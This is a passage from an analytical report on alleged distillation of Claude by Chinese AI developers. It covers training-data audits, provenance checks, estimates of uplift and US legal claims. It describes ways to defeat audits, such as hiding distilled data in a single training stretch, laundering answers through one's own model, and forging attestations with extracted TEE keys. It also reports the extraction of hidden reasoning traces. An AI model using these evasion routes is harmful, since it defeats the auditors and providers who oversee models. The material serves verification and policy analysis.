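Here $\mu(x_i)$ is the probability the suspect model gives to the passage, and $\mu_0(x_i)$ is the probability from an unrelated model, which corrects for some passages being easier to predict. If the suspect is independent of the original, its probabilities can't depend on the order in which somebody else shuffled the data. An auditor can therefore calculate the false-positive rate exactly, as with a randomly chosen watermark key.

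The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the owner can use many passages. A correlation of 0.005 over a million passages is five standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was about $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six of them. The models that were hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

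The test needs between 100,000 and several million tokens of queries for most models, and it can work even when an interface returns only text. Moonshot could in principle have used it on Composer 2, because Moonshot knows the order of K2.5's training data. Anthropic could also use it to look for a stolen copy of Claude. But the researchers tested it on models that had inherited weights, not on models trained on another model's text, so it hasn't been shown to detect distillation.

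The researchers found one case in which a model's training records were almost certainly wrong. The documentation for Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, says it was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the model's memory matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. The researchers could show this because the developers had published the exact order of both versions.

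### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a full procedure for checking what a model was trained on, using the same kind of memorization. The developer has to prepare for it before training begins.

1. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of every item in its dataset. If anyone alters an item, its hash changes completely. The developer then combines these hashes with a random number $r$ and hashes the result to get a seed: $s = H(H(d_1)\,H(d_2)\cdots H(d_n)\,r)$.
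2. A public program turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The developer trains the model in that order and saves checkpoints along the way.
3. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints. The auditor recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
4. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint remembers the text that the developer says came just before it. For a passage $d$ and weights $W$, the measure is the average loss on text kept out of training, minus the loss on $d$. If the average is 3.0 and the loss on the passage is 2.9, the score is 0.1. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the passage and then slowly decline.
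5. The auditor re-runs some stretches of training and checks that the results land close to the saved checkpoints. They won't match exactly, because computer chips introduce small differences.

The seed prevents the developer from making up a different dataset afterwards. If the developer changes one document, theseed produces new starting weights and a new order, and the saved checkpoints no longer match them. Without the seed, a developer could train a model on secret data first, then on a respectable dataset that it presents as all of its training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, discusses this trick.

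Choi and colleagues tested the procedure on a model with 124 million weights, and tested the memory effect on other models with up to a billion. The memory checks used 1% of the data and took about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The checks detected a record that joined two different training runs and another that contained invented checkpoints.

Undeclared extra text is a harder problem, and the one that matters most for distillation. The auditor can't test whether a model remembers text the auditor has never seen. Extra text does make the weights move further than expected between two checkpoints, and if the auditor re-runs that stretch of training without the text, the result won't match the later checkpoint. But Choi and colleagues say their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few stretches.

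Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches and the developer hid text in 50 of them. An auditor who re-ran 60 at random, using 6% of the original computation, would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with hidden text. If all the hidden text were in a single stretch, the chance would be only 6%. A distiller could easily fit its data into one stretch, since 1,000 good examples can be enough to change a model noticeably.

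The best response is probably for the auditor to re-run all of the supervised fine-tuning, where a developer would be most likely to use a teacher model's answers. That should be feasible even for a model as large as Kimi K3, because fine-tuning takes little computing. The auditor could then use the rest of the budget on samples from pretraining.

Choi and colleagues' procedure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which took most of the computing in Inkling's post-training, because the developer can't hash answers that the model hasn't written yet. A developer also can't apply the full procedure to a model it has already trained, unless it happened to choose the starting weights and data order as the procedure requires. Moonshot and Alibaba could still show an auditor their old checkpoints and let the auditor re-run parts of the training, but the auditor would find it harder to rule out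 that the record was constructed afterwards.

### Proving it without handing over the data

The auditor in this procedure sees the developer's data, code and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. A Chinese company is unlikely to show them to an American agency, let alone to Anthropic. An earlier paper, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggests that the developer give the auditor only hashes of these files. The developer would then load the files onto a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster would check the files against the hashes, run the tests and report only the result.

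Cryptography could in theory remove the need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing the numbers in it. Shavit suggests using one for a small part of the audit, to show that two hashed sets of weights are a certain distance apart. Proving the whole of training takes much more computation, because the developer has to do extra cryptographic work for every arithmetic operation. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered such methods impractically slow.

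The following year, cryptographers published a system called Kaizen that could prove the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. It needed about 15 minutes for each training step on a batch of 16 images. Kimi K3 has 280,000 times as many weights. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, proving a single step would take about eight years on the same equipment. Training a large model takes many thousands of steps on much bigger batches. Proving that a finished model produced a particular answer is easier, and another 2024 system did this for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Faster methods and more machines will help, but proving a frontier model's whole training would require an enormous improvement in speed.

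Secure hardware is much cheaper. Some processors, including Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, can run a program in a sealed mode that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to inspect. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A developer could train in this mode and publish signed statements that link the hash of its dataset to the hash of its weights.

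This method is vulnerable because the developer usually has physical control of the chips. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors. A developer with such a key could sign false statements, so training in a data centre run by someone else would be safer. American export controls also restrict China's access to Nvidia's best chips, and the American government would be unlikely to trust a signature from a chip made by Huawei.

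### Who wrote the declared data?

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that a model's weights came from a particular set of files, not who wrote those files. Suppose a developer asks Claude to write a function that finds the second-largest number in a list, labels the answer as its own model's work, and includes it in the declared dataset. The hashes will match, the re-run will reproduce the weights, and the model will have memorized the answer. The developer passes every check because it did train on that file.

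To close this gap, each item would need an unbroken record from its origin to the finished dataset. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can verify, would make the record hard to forge. The information the record should contain depends on where the developer says the item came from.

| Declared source | What the record would need | How false data could still get in |
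|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | that company's signature on the request, the answer, the model's name and the date | the developer removes the signature and declares another source |
| The developer's own model | the exact weights, the full prompt and the random seed | the prompt already contains another model's answer |
| A human writer | the writer's signature and drafts | the writer pastes in a chatbot's answer |
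| A web page | a copy with a date from an independent archive | the page quotes a chatbot |
| A model that graded answers | the grader's exact weights and instructions | the grader itself learned from a closed model |

Signatures from Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't be enough by themselves. They would help an honest developer show that it had permission to use an answer, but a distiller would delete them, so the auditor would have to treat any item without a record as being of unknown origin. That isn't realistic for the trillions of tokens in pretraining, which come mostly from unsigned web pages, though it is more realistic for the much smaller datasets used in post-training.

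Text from the developer's own model is the easiest to check. The auditor can load the recorded weights, enter the same prompt and seed, and compare the output with the recorded answer. The auditor would have to allow for an occasional different token, which small differences between chips may cause, but text that actually came from Claude would normally differ from the model's output within a few words. The auditor needs to test only a sample. If 2% of the records were false, 200 random checks would find at least one about 98% of the time.

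A developer distilling Claude could have its own model rewrite Claude's answers. The rewrites would pass this test because the developer's model did produce them. The record must therefore include every prompt in full, and any text inside a prompt needs its own record tracing it back to a person, a web page or a model. The same applies to programs that filter or edit the data. The developer would hash all the records together with the dataset and use that hash in the proof of training. Anyone could then check that the hash of the weights in the proof matches the model the developer has published.

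The chain of evidence is weakest where people contribute data. A signature can show that a particular contractor submitted an answer, but not that the contractor wrote it without a chatbot's help. A developer also can't show that a web page was written without such help, unless the copy was archived before chatbots became common.

A simpler check would use Anthropic's existing logs. An independent auditor could search the developer's declared dataset for the answers Anthropic sent to suspected accounts, without showing either company the other's files. Exact copies would be easy to find, and software that looks for similar passages could find lightly edited ones. For text generated since August 2026, the auditor could also look for Claude's watermark in the dataset, where it should be much stronger than in a model trained on that text.

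A search of this kind would miss heavily rewritten answers and any data the developer had not declared. The proof of training limits how much the developer can leave out, so the two checks work best together. Anthropic and the accused developer would have to open their records to the same auditor, voluntarily or under a legal order.

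## How much of the accused models' ability came from closed models?

In the September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, US security agencies say that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' AI development. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects that the Chinese companies benefit from closed models, but that he wouldn't call this a crucial factor in their post-training. Neither side has measured the effect.

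The most useful measure of a closed model's contribution is how much worse, later or more expensive the accused model would have been if its developer had used the best permitted substitute. Suppose a model scores 20% on a coding test after pretraining, 50% after fine-tuning on a closed model's answers, and 80% after reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning on an open-weight model's answers, followed by the same reinforcement learning, would have produced a score of 70%, then access to the closed model added only 10 points, even though the score rose by 30 during fine-tuning.

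### What a good teacher can add

Some of the best evidence for a large effect comes from a case in which DeepSeek's model was the teacher. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the set at around 4 billion tokens and describes the small models as trained to match R1's full output probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on finished text.

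The table shows results for student models from Alibaba's Qwen family on AIME (an American school maths competition), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It also includes a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on R1's text | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
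| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned on R1's text | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned on R1's text | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on R1's text | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The two 32B models started from the same base model. The one trained on R1's outputs scored about 26 points higher on AIME than the one trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and its training used much less computing. The smallest model trained on R1's outputs improved far less from the same data.

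The size of that gap depends on how well DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, which scored 79.5% on AIME. Alibaba credited reinforcement learning, but Rawat and colleagues' test pointed to R1 as a teacher of QwQ-32B, so the score may not show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

The s1 project, which a Stanford-led group published soon after R1, used far less data. The researchers picked 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000, choosing ones that were hard, varied and well written. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on reasoning traces for those questions from a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The Qwen model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53%, and training on 1,000 picked at random gave 37%. Those two scores differ from 50% by only one and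 four questions, because that year's AIME had 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points.

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so Qwen probably already knew enough to solve many of these problems, and the traces taught it to work through them at length and check its steps. A small amount of another model's output can therefore have a large effect, but only on a model that is already well pretrained. The s1 group later got better results by replacing Gemini's traces with those of R1, an open model, so Qwen didn't need a closed model to learn from.

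Epoch AI tried to express gains like these as savings in computing. On GPQA, the distilled Qwen models matched models that had used several times more pretraining. On MATH, the apparent saving was a hundredfold or more, which Epoch AI distrusted because it was so much larger. It also considered broader evidence, such as Olmo 3, which trained on a sixth as many tokens as similar open models but beat them by using methods that included distillation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

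Anthropic is better placed to test this than anyone outside the accused companies. It says its research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in agentic tasks, coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says the gains spread to other areas, so a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the exchanges contained little about either.

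Anthropic did not publish the size of the gains, the student model it used or what it compared that model with. It described the number of exchanges only as "fewer than those harvested", which is a loose limit because its September counts range from 400,000 for Xiaomi to 151 million for Alibaba. A base model fine-tuned on Claude's answers should easily beat the same model without fine-tuning, but that wouldn't show that the answers had to come from Claude.

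### What a developer still has to do itself

Researchers were sceptical of how much a model could gain from imitating another's output even before the current dispute. In 2023 a group at Berkeley fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. People rated the resulting models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on harder tests, the models showed little or no improvement at tasks the training examples didn't cover, and starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples. The models were trained on short answers without long reasoning, which may be why the later results with R1 were so much better.

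The best model also isn't always the best teacher. In 2025 the OpenThoughts project ran more than 1,000 experiments on reasoning data and found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. Researchers have revisited the question since, and in the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand said that nobody had found the strongest model to be the best source of fine-tuning data. Lambert said he didn't know whether training Olmo on the reasoning of Claude or Gemini would make it smarter. If he and Brand are right, access to Claude is less of an advantage than Claude's scores suggest, though the accused developers may have found ways to use it that they haven't published.

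DeepSeek's account of R1 is the strongest published case that a developer can produce reasoning ability without a teacher model. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, using programs to check the final answers. This stage of training used no other model's answers. The AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

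When *Nature*'s referees asked about OpenAI, DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model may have picked up some of those models' output from web pages. According to the paper, the base model's data ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek also repeated the reinforcement learning on a small Alibaba maths model older than o1, with good results. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* he couldn't be certain that R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications made it unlikely that DeepSeek had needed them.

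That is good evidence about maths and coding problems with answers a program can check. It covers the January 2025 version of R1, and DeepSeek could have trained its later models differently. Most of the campaigns Anthropic describes took place in 2026 and targeted agentic skills. To train those skills, a developer has to build realistic software environments as well as checkable questions.

Moonshot has published a good deal about how it built Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes two changes to the network's design. The first gives three-quarters of the attention layers a fixed-size memory, which reduces the computing needed for long inputs. The second lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, a network with the second change matched a standard network's performance with 20% less computing.

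Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, K2. K3 also uses 104 billion weights for each token, compared with 32 billion for K2. If Moonshot trained both on the same number of tokens, K3's training used about 3.3 times as much computing. Combined with the efficiency gain, that is equivalent to training K2 with about eight times as much computing, which would explain a large improvement without any help from Claude. But the 2.5 figure includes better "data recipes" as well as better engineering, and Moonshot hasn't said what those recipes contained. NVIDIA's description of K3 lists the size and sources of its training text as undisclosed.

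The same uncertainty applies to post-training. Moonshot began with supervised fine-tuning, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's technical report. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models and distilled them into one. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, says that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the sealed virtual computers in which a model practises, during training and evaluation. No closed model could have done that work for Moonshot. But Moonshot trained all nine specialists after the fine-tuning, so any text from Claude used in that step could have influenced all of them.

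Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now contributes more to a model's ability. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a subject where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and needs good examples to begin with. On the podcast he put that benefit at a few months in a particular subject. He also thinks Fable came out too late to have affected K3.

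Closed models could still grade the attempts, but Lambert says that using one as strong as Fable would cost too much. A rough estimate suggests that this depends on the task. Inkling's training involved about 30 million attempts. Grading them at 20,000 tokens each would mean reading 600 billion tokens, which would cost $1.8 million at K3's price of $3 per million tokens. Fable cost about three times as much as K3 per task in one set of tests, so the bill might be $5 million, which a large developer could afford. For long agentic tasks of 200,000 tokens, it would be $50 million, and Lambert's objection looks much stronger. A developer using stolen credentials might pay very little but would still have to wait for a slow model and hide tens of millions of requests.

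Fast progress has other explanations too. Epoch AI points out that several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, partly because OpenAI had shown that it was possible. Ideas also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs. Lambert and Brand think Chinese developers have recently gained much more computing power, through smuggled chips and chips in countries such as Malaysia. Those developers also have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training.

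### How much text did the developers collect?

The exchange counts convert only roughly into tokens. The low estimate below assumes 2,000 tokens per exchange, about the length of a question with a reasoned answer. The high estimate assumes 25,000, the top of the range Lambert used. For comparison, Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on a set of 20 billion tokens. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

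| Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | Compared with K2's pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (DeepSeek, February disclosure) | 0.3 to 3.8 billion | 1.5% to 19% | 0.002% to 0.02% |
| 16 million (three companies, February disclosure) | 32 to 400 billion | 1.6 to 20 times | 0.2% to 2.6% |
| 151 million (Alibaba, September disclosure) | 300 billion to 3.8 trillion | 15 to 190 times | 2% to 24% |

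DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered if it chose them well and used them to teach one skill. The high estimate of their size is almost as large as the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models, and s1 needed only 1,000 examples. Lambert called the exchanges negligible, which is reasonable for a general-purpose model.

The larger counts are far more than fine-tuning requires. Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts, so Alibaba could have discarded 99% of its exchanges and still had enough. The high estimate for Alibaba is large enough to matter in pretraining, but it almost certainly overstates the amount of new text.

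A coding agent sends the whole conversation again with every request, so adding up the tokens in its requests counts the same text many times. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The requests contain 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 40,000, for a total of 820,000. The conversation itself is only 40,000 tokens long, so the total overstates its length by a factor of about 20. Some of those 40,000 tokens will also be files and error messages that Claude didn't write.

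The security agencies described "billions of tokens" over "millions" of exchanges, which fits an average of around a thousand tokens per exchange. That average is nearer to the low assumption, but the agencies didn't say whether they counted only the models' answers.

A token count is least informative where a developer used Claude to grade or clean data. A grade may be a single number, so a million grades would add almost nothing to the training text, but they could determine which 100,000 examples the developer keeps or which attempts reinforcement learning rewards. A token count also doesn't reflect quality. One trace that shows how to recover from a mistake in a difficult program may improve a model more than a thousand routine answers, and the accusers haven't published the exchanges that would let anyone judge their quality.

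### Do the safeguards carry over?

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse "do not transfer" to a distilled model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, is the only official evaluation of K3 so far. In its tests, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or to attack a simulated network.

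That result supports Anthropic's description of K3, but it doesn't show that distillation caused the weakness. A developer that never used Claude and did little safety training would get the same result. Many of Claude's safeguards are also separate programs that check requests and answers, so a model trained on Claude's text couldn't learn them. The evaluators switched off such safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the assessment doesn't compare how often K3 and its rivals refuse requests.

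CAISI's evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was more mixed. GLM-5.2 also helped with exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. But it appeared harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, so an accusation of distillation doesn't by itself predict how safe a model will be. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around even good safeguards.

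On Artificial Analysis's general index, K3 scored 57 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The gap was much wider in the K3 evaluation's hacking tests. The evaluators gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most successful models.

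A distiller that could collect Claude's ordinary coding answers but not its hacking skills might end up with a model like this, and so might a developer that worked harder on ordinary programming. K3 came close to Fable in general ability but not to the leaders in hacking, which limits how far Anthropic's point about gains spreading between subjects can apply to it. The assessment was preliminary and estimated K3's overall hacking ability from only one set of tests.

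In *Import AI 465*, Clark suggests that K3 is brittle because Moonshot may have tuned it to popular benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the comparison, but the hacking results are consistent with his view. If Moonshot did tune K3 that way, the benchmarks exaggerate both K3's ability and how much of Claude's ability it could have copied.

### The experiment that would measure the effect

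To find out what a closed model contributed, a developer would train the same model several times, changing only the disputed data. Each run would start from the checkpoint the developer saved just before introducing that data.

| Version | What the developer changes | What a lower score than the original's would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | |
| Removed | leaves out the closed model's answers | the answers helped |
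| Replaced | uses an open-weight model's answers to the same questions | the closed model was a better teacher than the substitute |
| Regraded | uses its own model for grading and cleaning | the closed model's judgement helped |

Comparing the original with the replaced version matters most for the dispute, because it measures what the developer gained by breaking the rules. The developer would also have to remove everything derived from the disputed answers. If it left in place a grader trained on Claude's scores, Claude would still influence the "removed" version.

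Each version then needs the same reinforcement learning, because later training could shrink or increase an early advantage. This makes the experiment expensive, so the developer could use a smaller model from the same family. The developer could also train each version a few times with different random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance.

The tests have to be large as well. If two models both score about a fraction $p$ on separate sets of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

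$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When two models each score near 80% on 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.5 percentage points, so a real difference of two points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it at the usual 95% level would take roughly 3,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones. The questions should also be new, in case either model has seen the answers.

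Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, said it is an open question how much a model gains from better teacher data when the other training stages stay the same. He doubts anybody will publish the answer, because a developer would have to reveal how it got the closed model's reasoning.

Anthropic could do part of it alone. It has the exchanges it attributes to Moonshot, and Moonshot has published the weights of K2's base model. Anthropic could fine-tune one copy of that model on those exchanges and another on an open-weight model's answers to the same questions, put both through the same reinforcement learning, and publish the scores. This would help estimate how much the exchanges could improve a model like K2, but it would not show which exchanges Moonshot kept or how it used them.

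## Is training on a closed model's outputs against the law?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer may train its model on a closed model's answers without permission. As of early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have sued any of the developers they accuse of doing so, although *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese expert who complained that Anthropic was using litigation to protect a monopoly. Without a ruling on distillation, lawyers have to reason from rulings about older kinds of copying, such as scraping websites.

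In a civil suit, the company would have to show that its account is more likely true than not. It wouldn't always have to prove all four links of the claim, as the table shows.

| Legal claim | Access | Collection | Use in training | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | yes | no | depends on the clause | for large damages |
| Computer fraud | yes | usually | no | no |
| Trade secrets | yes | yes | no, if the developer used improper means | for large damages |
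| Copyright | no | yes | no | for large damages |
| Unfair competition (China) | yes | this or use | this or collection | probably, to show harm |

### Terms of service

In terms published in 2025, the three companies worded their bans on training rival models differently. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's terms for the Gemini programming interface barred using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". Anthropic's commercial terms barred access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

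To enforce its clause, OpenAI would have to prove that its output went into a competing model, which its own records can't normally show. A customer breaks Anthropic's contract by using Claude for the forbidden purpose, even if it later throws the answers away, and Anthropic could try to prove that purpose from its logs. Anthropic has an even simpler argument against the Chinese developers, because since September 2025 it has refused service to any company more than half Chinese-owned, wherever the company operates.

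A contract binds only the parties to it, and when a proxy service opens the account, the service accepts the terms, not the developer. Anthropic could still hold the developer to them if the reseller was acting on the developer's behalf, as it alleges of MiniMax and its shell company. If the reseller was independent, Anthropic could sue the developer for inducing the reseller to break its contract, but it would have to show that the developer knew about the terms and meant to cause the breach. A developer that bought old transcripts from a data vendor has an even stronger defence, because it may never have accepted any terms, and a restriction in one customer's contract doesn't bind whoever later obtains the text.

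A developer that did accept the terms might argue that copyright law overrides them. Federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that would create a private version of copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California used this reasoning to dismiss contract claims by X, Elon Musk's social network, against a company that had scraped its users' public posts. X didn't own the posts, and the judge wouldn't let it control their copying by contract. But in 1996 a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory, even though the listings had no copyright. Claude's answers resemble the listings in that respect, so a company suing over them would want a court that follows the 1996 ruling.

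Even a successful claim might recover little money. Contract damages normally cover the loss that the breach caused, and Anthropic says that much of the traffic it blocked was paid for. To recover more than unpaid bills, it would need evidence that training on its outputs improved a rival's model and that it lost customers as a result. An order to stop would be easier to win, but an American court would struggle to enforce one against a company with no assets or operations in the United States.

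### Computer fraud and circumvention

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation, or to use authorised access to reach information that is off limits. A plaintiff under the Act does not have to prove that anyone trained a model.

The developer's best defence is that it had an ordinary account and merely used it for a purpose the company disliked. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database, and the Supreme Court cleared him of this offence. He was allowed to use the database, and his improper motive didn't turn the search into hacking. By the same logic, a paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers has broken a contract but hasn't committed hacking.

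That defence gets weaker once the company has told the customer to stop using its service. In 2016 an appeals court held that Power Ventures, a small social-networking company, broke the law by continuing to enter Facebook's computers after Facebook had formally demanded that it stop and blocked its connection. If Anthropic had sent Alibaba a similar letter before closing its accounts, Alibaba's alleged move to new ones would much more closely resemble what Power Ventures did. Access through stolen API keys is an even clearer case, because neither the key's owner nor the AI company agreed to it. Prosecutors would then have to show that the developer, and not just its reseller, knew about the theft.

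Prosecutors might prefer to charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that a contractor could commit wire fraud by lying to win a contract, even if it meant to do the work and cause no financial loss. A developer that pays for Claude under a false name is in a somewhat similar position, although a court would have to decide whether access to a model counts as property. The House committee on competition with China has recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Prosecutors would have to prove a criminal case beyond a reasonable doubt against particular people, most of whom would probably be in China.

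Another possible claim is under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. But someone who logs in with a working password hasn't necessarily got around such a measure, even if they lied to get the password, and some courts have rejected claims on that ground. It's also unclear which copyrighted work the measure protects. The software that runs Claude may qualify, but a distiller doesn't copy it, and Claude's answers may not be copyrighted.

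### Trade secrets

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It is illegal to acquire such information by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. Reverse engineering, studying a product to work out how it was made, is lawful. Distillation through false accounts has features of both misrepresentation and reverse engineering.

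Ordinary answers are hard to call secret because Anthropic sells them to millions of people, who are free to publish them. Anthropic's best reply comes from *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute between rival providers of life-insurance quotes. Anyone could get a quote from Compulife's website for free, but the defendants hired a hacker whose software collected more than 43 million. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated it.

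The Compulife case differs because the hacker copied a large part of an existing database. Claude has no stored table of answers and writes new text for each request. Courts expect the owner of a secret to identify it precisely, so Anthropic would have to say exactly what the distiller took, and "Claude's ability to write software" is probably too vague.

Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate for trade secret protection, since rivals can profit from them and several developers allegedly obtained them by trickery. Anthropic's October safeguards would help it argue that it takes reasonable steps to protect the traces, though a defendant would point out that a cleverly worded question was enough to get them before then.

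The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) argues in *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) that trade-secret law fits distillation badly because the owner can't easily connect its model's outputs with a rival's abilities. That makes damages hard to prove, but it is less of an obstacle to proving the violation, since acquiring a secret by improper means is illegal whether or not the acquirer uses it.

### Copyright, and what American companies did themselves

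Copyright is the weakest claim. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office says that simply writing a prompt doesn't make someone the author of the answer. Nobody, therefore, owns the copyright in most of what Claude writes. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign any rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it, so even if a court decided that Claude's answers were protected, Anthropic wouldn't be the obvious owner. A Beijing court ruled in 2023 that a person who had made an image with an AI program owned the copyright in it. If that ruling applied to text, a Chinese developer accused of stealing Claude's answers might own the copyright in them.

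Chinese officials and some American critics say that companies that trained on other people's books and articles shouldn't complain. Chen and Zhang quote a former head of research at SenseTime who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In court, these companies have relied on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, especially when the copier makes something new and doesn't replace the original in its market. The first three important American rulings on AI training, all from 2025, don't give them a general licence.

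- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones wasn't. Anthropic then agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed sales of their books. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many other cases.
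- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected the defence. Ross had built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, using about 25,000 sets of questions and answers that a contractor had written with the help of Westlaw's summaries of legal points.

Trial judges made these decisions, so other judges needn't follow them, and new suits keep arriving. The owners of the rights to 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley are suing Anthropic for nearly $50 million for training on the lyrics, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*.

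Ross's case looks a lot like distillation, because the company paid for question-and-answer pairs derived from a competitor's product and used them to train a rival product. Ross lost because people had written the summaries and Thomson Reuters owned the copyright, a problem that a company distilling Claude doesn't have. If American companies win on fair use, their argument will help distillers too. If they lose, they will owe money to authors without gaining any rights over Claude's answers.

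The companies can fairly say that they object instead to false identities, stolen cards and broken contracts. But they face similar accusations. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its users' posts in breach of its terms, and alleged that Anthropic's software had returned to the site more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped. Anthropic argued that copyright law overrides Reddit's claims, the same defence a distiller would use against Anthropic's own terms.

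None of this makes the campaigns against Claude lawful, because a defendant usually can't escape a contract or fraud claim by showing that the claimant wronged somebody else. The objection is much stronger against the US government's description of distillation as theft, because it has not described American companies' use of pirated books that way.

### Chinese competition law

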